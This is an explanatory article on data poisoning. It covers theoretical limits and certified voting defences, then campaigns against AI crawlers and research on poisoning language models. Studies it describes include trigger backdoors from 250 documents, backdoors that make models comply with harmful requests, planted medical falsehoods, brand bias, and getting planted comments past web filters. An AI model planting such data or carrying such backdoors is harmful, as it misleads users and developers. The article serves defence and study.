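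Seeing the training data can provably help a poisoning attacker. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) compares two attackers who both know the learning method and the data distribution. The data-oblivious attacker has to submit the poison before the training records are drawn, while the data-aware attacker sees the records first. Both aim to change which features LASSO selects.

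For data from certain normal (bell-shaped) distributions, Deng and colleagues proved that the data-aware attacker is strictly stronger than one who knows only the distribution. A likely reason is that, in any one sample, some irrelevant feature will match the labels fairly well by chance. Only an attacker who sees the sample can tell which feature that is and add records that push it into the selection. In some of their experiments, though, an attacker who had seen 20% of the training data did little better than one who had seen none.

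The proof still allows for attacks that don't need the training data. Xiao and colleagues' attack on LASSO worked about as well when they prepared it on similar files instead. But their attacker controlled up to a fifth of the data, and an attacker with that much poison may not need to choose it as carefully.

An attacker who injects inadequate data usually sees none of the training set and may know little about its distribution. The attack can still do harm, but rough knowledge of the distribution helps. Against SpamBayes, for example, the Usenet word list worked better than the spelling dictionary.

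Deng and colleagues suggest that the gap gives developers a security reason to keep their training data private. They distinguish this from relying on a secret method, because the attacker may know everything except which records the developer drew. The protection is weaker for public image sets such as LAION-400M, whose publishers list every link and caption.

### A limit that no filter can beat

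Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the strongest possible attacker. This attacker has unlimited computing power, knows the correct answers and the state of the learning program, and can replace a given share of the training examples with anything at all. If that share reaches

e/(1 + e),

no learning method can guarantee an error below e. As *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* puts it, this holds however much data the developer collects. For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.76%, so a developer who wants that guarantee has to keep the malicious share below 4.8%.

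To see where the formula comes from, suppose a loan dataset has 2,000 genuine records, of which 100 (5%) describe applicants with identical details who all repaid. An attacker adds 100 more records with the same details, labelled "defaulted", and so controls 100 of the 2,100 records, or 4.76%.

The dataset would look exactly the same if those applicants had really defaulted and the attacker had added the "repaid" records. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same details will therefore be wrong about all of these applicants in one of the two cases, and they make up 5% of the people it judges.

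For random flips between two classes, the corresponding limit on the share of wrong labels is 50%. An attacker needs a much smaller share because they place every false record where it creates a tie. Someone who sends inadequate data blindly is unlikely to achieve this placement.

Under this limit, no method can guarantee an error below 3% when there are three poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, but the Enron spam classifier's error reached 24%. A better method might in principle have avoided much of that damage, though the formula doesn't show that a practical one exists. A developer with outside information can do better than the limit. For the loan data, a few trusted repayment records for those 100 applicants would break the tie.

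### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can limit the effect of poisoned records without identifying them. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote, so one bad record affects only one model. For this to work, adding a record must not move other records between parts. A program can ensure this by assigning each record to a part according to a hash of the record's content.

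Suppose 100 models vote on a photo, with 70 for "parrot" and 30 for "dog". Each model that switches from "parrot" to "dog" reduces the lead by two. After 20 switches the vote is tied at 50 each, and after 21 "dog" wins. If ties go to "parrot", the prediction is certified against

(70 − 30)/2 = 20

added records, meaning that no 20 records, however cleverly designed, can change it. If ties go to "dog", the number is 19. The certificate covers only the stability of the answer. If the 70 models are wrong, it guarantees the wrong answer just as firmly.

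The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little data. If 50,000 photos in ten equal classes are split among 100 models, each model gets about 50 photos per class. With 1,000 models, each gets about five. Voting corrects some of the mistakes, but not those that most of the models share. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare classes. Dahme's traffic recordings had about 182 trucks for training, which would leave fewer than two per model if they were split among 100 models. The loss depends on the dataset and the number of models, so a developer has to measure it on clean test data before deciding whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy.

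Using fewer models would preserve more accuracy, but ten models can't certify a prediction against more than five records under this calculation, even if they all agree. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, show that for label flips the certified number is often too low, because the calculation assumes that one flipped label is always enough to change a model's vote. They instead calculate how many flips each model would need. If every "parrot" model in the example needed five, an attacker would have to make 21 × 5 = 105 flips to change the result, so the prediction would be certified against 104.

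On CIFAR-10, ten models using this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more flipped labels, for the median test image, than 1,000 models using the older one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained this result for infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation that they can analyse exactly. The result covers flipped labels but not added records, so it offers no guarantee against irrelevant inputs.

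Certificates for single predictions don't show how many predictions an attacker could change at once. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates the smallest share of predictions in a test group that would stay correct if the attacker had one fixed amount of poison to use against all of them. It also applies voting to text generation by treating the choice of each next word or word fragment as a classification.

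The guarantee covers only 20 records, whereas an attacker could have controlled tens of thousands of LAION-400M images by buying expired domains. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* therefore proposes limiting how long an attack lasts instead of how many records it adds, using the dates on which records were created. For example, a developer could train each voting model on a different month's data. An attacker who was active for only two months would then affect at most two models, however many records they added. The developer would need reliable dates, and an attacker who started early and kept going could still affect most of the models.

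## Junk text and false ratings in language-model training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web. Nobody labels this text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next. The nearest equivalent of a mislabelled input is therefore a false statement, in which a sensible opening has a wrong continuation, and the nearest equivalent of an irrelevant input is a page of random characters.

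### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep out, but crawlers can ignore it. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's crawler was accused in 2024 of hitting some sites a million or more times a day. Some programmers responded with tarpits, an idea borrowed from anti-spam tools. A tarpit generates pages whose links lead only to more generated pages, so a crawler that follows every link may never leave. Some tarpits fill these pages with Markov text, which a program produces by picking each word from those that followed the previous word in a sample. Short stretches look like English, but the sentences make no sense. Tarpits waste the crawler's time, and the nonsense could also harm a model if it reaches a training set.

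The internet company Cloudflare offers its customers a milder version. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that when the company's systems detect a crawler ignoring a no-crawl request, they add hidden links to a network of AI-written pages. The pages have nothing to do with the site, but they are about real science because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. The network is meant to use up the crawler's resources and to identify bots, since no human visitor would follow four hidden links through irrelevant text. These pages are irrelevant to someone collecting one site's articles, but a general language model may learn from them much as it would from any other accurate prose.

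Poison Fountain is openly hostile to AI. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project started in early January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links in their pages to a stream of bad training data. Much of the data is computer code with logic errors. The organisers believe that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that regulation can't contain it because it has already spread. A member told the news site The Register that people in the group work for major US AI companies.

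Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai write absurd false news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. The forum opened in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the posts are clearly satire.

Critics doubt both the ethics and the usefulness of these campaigns. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate models, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text. The media researcher Robbie Ford told AdNews that AI companies will tolerate some poison on Reddit because of everything else they can learn from the site.

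None of these accounts includes a test of a model trained on a campaign's text. Landymore wrote in January that it was not yet known how many sites would join Poison Fountain or whether AI companies could easily filter out the data. Cloudflare doesn't say how much crawler time its maze has wasted. Measuring the effect would require training one version of a model with the planted text and one without, and only the AI companies know which of the pages they collected were used in training.

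### Search answers are weak evidence of poisoning

The best-known successes of these campaigns involve search. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo told users in an AI summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a story that r/poisonai had spread. Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that the company uses other firms' models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. That model came out in 2025, so its training data can't have included posts about a death in June 2026, although AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed" the claim.

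An AI search tool finds web pages that match a question and gives them to a trained model to summarise. The model's parameters don't change. A false summary shows that the tool retrieved a bad page and the model relied on it.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship, published an article ranking himself first, and found leading chatbots repeating his claims within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article through search, because pretraining a large model takes far longer than a day. Google's search summaries also described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski uses the cat to show how easily people can expose the limits of AI systems.

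Asking the model again with its search tool turned off is a rough test of whether a false claim came from search or training. If the claim disappears, the model was probably repeating a page it had just received. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, though it may also have made it up. Errors from search are easier to fix than errors in a model's parameters, which can require more training to remove. AdNews found in August that DuckDuckGo appeared to have corrected the rabies answer.

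### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish. This is the result that most encourages the campaigners, and SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says that the project drew on research of this kind. However, the models produced gibberish only after a particular trigger phrase, so the attack is a backdoor.

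Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

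To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Souly and colleagues compared the text each model produced for 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

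The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Without the trigger, the models wrote coherently, so the experiment is no evidence that 250 documents of plain junk would damage a model in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues also inserted the documents directly into the training data, where they did not have to get past a web filter. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

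They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. This time they tried to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### Why a trigger escapes dilution

A made-up phrase appears in no clean document, so adding clean text gives the model no examples of how the phrase should continue. Plain junk has less influence because the model also learns from all the good text that begins in a similar way. The rare word in the SpamBayes example was easier to poison than the common one for the same reason.

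The table shows a simplified case with 250 poisoned documents. It gives what share of the documents with a particular feature are poisoned, first in a small dataset and then in one 20 times larger.

| Feature of the 250 documents | Clean documents with it, small dataset | Poisoned share | Clean documents with it, large dataset | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up trigger | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
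| An obscure topic | 1,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| Ordinary English | 10 million | 0.0025% | 200 million | 0.000125% |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, which shows that a neural network needs a certain number of examples to learn a trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that success depends on how many separate training steps include poisoned examples. When they packed many poisoned examples into each step, the attack needed more of them in total.

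Few studies have measured plain junk in pretraining. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. They then tested both on clean text and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C εᵃ,

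where ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. For a fixed number of junk documents, ε falls as the dataset grows, so the damage falls too. How quickly it falls depends on a.

The simplest theory gives a = 2. A well-trained model's error is near a minimum, where a small change in the parameters hardly affects it. If poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, the error rises in proportion to ε². Reducing the poison to a tenth would then reduce the added error to a hundredth.

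Halder and colleagues' language models gave an exponent that wasn't a whole number, which this theory can't explain. They think rare but informative examples may be responsible. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, but one that lets them count fully also gives poison more influence. In a simplified mathematical model of this trade-off, the exponent depends on q, which describes how common extreme examples are, and on how much data there is:

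- a = q/(q + 2) when the number of features grows in step with the number of training examples.
- a = 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful compared with features.

If q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so a tenfold reduction in poison would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. In both cases, dilution reduces the damage by less than the simplest theory predicts.

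The researchers acknowledge that the link from this mathematical model to real language models is a hypothesis. They also used higher poisoning rates than the trigger studies because they wanted to measure a general loss of quality. The constants changed during training and with model size, so the curve can't be used to predict precisely how a very small amount of junk would affect a much larger model.

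### Medical falsehoods

Adding false claims about one topic is a more targeted form of poisoning than adding junk text, but less targeted than planting a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues had an AI system write medical misinformation, added it to the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and trained language models on the result. An ordinary question about the topic was enough to bring out the false claims, so no trigger was needed.

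NYU Langone, the hospital where the researchers work, reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens increased harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase at 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure means little without the clean model's error rate, because clean models make mistakes too. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, it would raise a 7% error rate only to about 7.3%.

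The poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical topics that the false articles didn't cover, yet they scored about as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. An interviewee in Fortune (2025) similarly said that a model that has stopped responding is easier to notice than one that has become somewhat worse.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The articles would total 20 million tokens, or 500 each. Unlike the figure of 250 documents, this estimate assumes that the number of articles must grow in proportion to the dataset, so ten times as much clean text would require 400,000 articles. According to NYU Langone's summary, the researchers injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the passage TechSpot quotes from the study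 shows that the LLaMA 2 attack was hypothetical.

A poisoning rate that looks tiny across all the training data can be substantial within a single topic. If 0.01% of the training data concerned the targeted topic, planted text equal to 0.001% of the total would make up about a tenth of the text on that topic.

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend testing medical models on complex cases as well as exam questions. They expect a poisoned model's faulty logic to show when it works through a difficult diagnosis. This is plausible, but they have not tested this idea on a poisoned model, and a case unrelated to the planted falsehood might not reveal the fault.

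### Biased comments about brands

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues ran another experiment without a trigger. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, and added them to the pretraining data. They measured how often the model gave the favoured company's name a higher probability than the rival's in new comparisons. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

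They tested the models after pretraining and again after fine-tuning on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation. The table gives the average percentage for three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | Pretrained: no poison | 0.001% | 0.1% | Fine-tuned: no poison | 0.001% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3 | 58.3 | 73.9 | 56.5 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| 260 million | 53.3 | 59.8 | 73.0 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
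| 1.3 billion | 52.5 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 54.0 |

Poisoning even 0.001% of the training data shifted the largest pretrained model by 11 points. After fine-tuning, the shift was about 2 points, and using 100 times as much poison hardly changed it. A shift that small is weak evidence of lasting bias, because each pair of companies was tested with only 20 comparisons.

The poison was also highly repetitive. The researchers used 40 question-and-answer pairs for each pair of companies. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens each, every question-and-answer pair would have appeared about 260 times. A real campaign might have to vary its wording more to get past filters that search for repeated passages, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would weaken the attack.

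### Training on low-quality posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied poor text that nobody had planted. They continued the pretraining of four existing language models on junk posts from X, formerly Twitter. One definition of junk covered short, popular posts, and another covered posts with sensational or superficial content. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of text from other posts.

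Under the first definition of junk, raising its share from 0% to 100% lowered one model's score from 74.9 to 57.2 on a test of science reasoning and from 84.4 to 52.3 on a test of finding information in long texts. The models often skipped steps in their reasoning. Further training on instructions and clean text only partly restored the original scores.

In the experiment, junk text lowered performance on ordinary tasks without any trigger. But the worst results came from a final stage of training made up entirely of junk, which is very different from a small amount scattered through pretraining. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the last batches of training data should be chosen carefully than that a few hundred planted pages can do serious harm.

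### Flipped preferences and false ratings

After pretraining, many developers use people's preferences to improve the model. A rater sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The rater's choice is a label, so a rater who picks the worse answer creates a mislabelled input.

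A common formula turns the scores r of answers A and B into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If 90% of honest raters prefer A to B, a perfectly fitted reward model scores A about 2.2 points higher. If someone flips 20% of the choices at random, the share for A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05, though A still scores higher. As with the trucks labelled as cars, an attacker could do more damage by concentrating the flips on one narrow topic.

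In practice, random errors can do more harm than this calculation suggests. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested models that write summaries and hold conversations. They found that raising the share of wrong preferences by 10 percentage points could lower the trained model's win rate in comparisons by 30 percentage points.

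Rando and Tramèr, whose work Souly and colleagues cite, poisoned preference data to create a backdoor. Their attacker added a trigger to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better. About 5% of the preferences had to be false for the backdoor to survive the training of both the reward model and the language model. That is a far larger share than in the pretraining experiment, partly because the attacker could influence the language model only through the reward model's scores.

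Chatbot users can supply false ratings without working for a labelling company. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) had a user ask a model to choose at random between a normal answer and one with a planted claim. The user then gave a thumbs-up to the planted claim or a thumbs-down to the normal answer. After training on these votes, the model became more likely to make the claim in reply to ordinary questions, without a trigger. Per-user limits, which Bursztein recommends for spam reports, would make this attack harder.

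### Getting a comment through the web filters

Planted text has to pass several automatic filters to reach a pretraining set. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a comment left under a web page is to get through. They copied pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, replaced real comments in the copies with planted ones, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. Each percentage in the table applies to the pages left after the previous step.

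| Step | Pages that pass |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The program that extracts the text keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| Language test | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so getting 250 planted comments into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting.

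That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every page with comments as open to planted ones. In another sample, only 23% of pages with comments had forms that accepted posts without an account. Applying that share would reduce the overall chance to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues also note that some sites may block automated posts in ways their analysis could not detect. However, an attacker can skip pages that have no suitable form.

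The filters removed most of the planted comments by rejecting the pages containing them. Pages with their original comments passed the last three steps only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with planted ones (5.5%). Advertisements were much harder to use. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archive, because browsers load most advertisements separately from the page.

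### What each filter removes

**Deduplication** removes repeated documents, so it would stop someone from publishing the same page of junk thousands of times to fill a training set. It does little against a tarpit or Cloudflare's maze, which can produce a different page for every request. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents had no effect on planted comments. The same comment under 1,000 different articles gives 1,000 different documents, and a filter that compares whole pages will keep them all. Searching for repeated sentences could catch these comments but would miss reworded false claims.

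**Language tests** reject random characters and text in unwanted languages. The Dolma 3 test requires a page to have a more than 65% probability of being in English and to contain at least two very common English words. Markov text can pass because it consists of English words, and so can well-written lies.

**Perplexity tests** look for improbable sequences of words. No model can predict tokens chosen at random from a list of 200,000, so text made from them has a perplexity of about 200,000 if the model uses the same list. A suitable cut-off would catch the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents and probably most Markov text. Faulty code is harder to detect. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, so the perplexity is 2. If an attacker replaces one token with a wrong one that the model gives a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises only to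 2.08. Running the code with tests might reveal the error, but code copied from a web page often comes without tests.

Quality classifiers compare a document with examples of writing that developers want to keep. They can remove nonsense and poorly written pages, but they don't check facts. In one of Graf and colleagues' tests, a page containing a comment that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed with a quality score almost 300 times the minimum for its subject. The researchers also had an AI system repeatedly rewrite planted comments using the filters' results, but this did not significantly improve their chances of passing. The comments were already fluent, and the classifier scored the whole page.

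Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in better prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this with four kinds of planted text:

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger phrase in a harmful conversation | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

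Rewriting removes gibberish and most triggers because they don't belong in good prose. But it keeps the meaning of ordinary sentences, so about two-thirds of the biased claims survived. In the harmful conversations, the trigger usually disappeared but the harmful content remained in 70% of cases. Relying on rewriting would protect a developer fairly well from Souly and colleagues' attack but poorly from medical misinformation.

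**Source lists** block known bad websites or admit only approved ones. Goh and colleagues recommend using reputable sources with more human moderation and recording where the text came from and how developers filtered it. Choosing such sources would exclude many tarpits and anonymous junk pages. An approved site can still carry false comments, and its owner can join Poison Fountain or let the domain expire. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, or comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating new comments with more suspicion. Developers can avoid Cloudflare's maze more simply by obeying no-crawl requests, because Cloudflare shows it only to crawlers it suspects of ignoring them.

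**Fact-checking** is the only one of these filters that can identify a fluent falsehood from its meaning. Alber and colleagues' program extracts medical relationships from a passage and checks them against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as "this drug treats that disease". It flags the passage if the graph doesn't support them. The program caught 91.9% of harmful passages, according to NYU Langone. Artsi and colleagues give its F1 score as 85.7%. This score combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that were correct, so the two figures imply that about 80% of the program's flags were correct.

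However, Alber and colleagues used the check on the answers of finished models, not to filter training text. Filtering would be much harder because planted text is so rare. If 0.001% of passages were false and the check wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, it would discard nearly 1,100 good passages for every false one it caught. It could also reject a new medical finding not yet in the graph. For most subjects outside medicine, a developer would first have to find or build a database reliable enough to check against.
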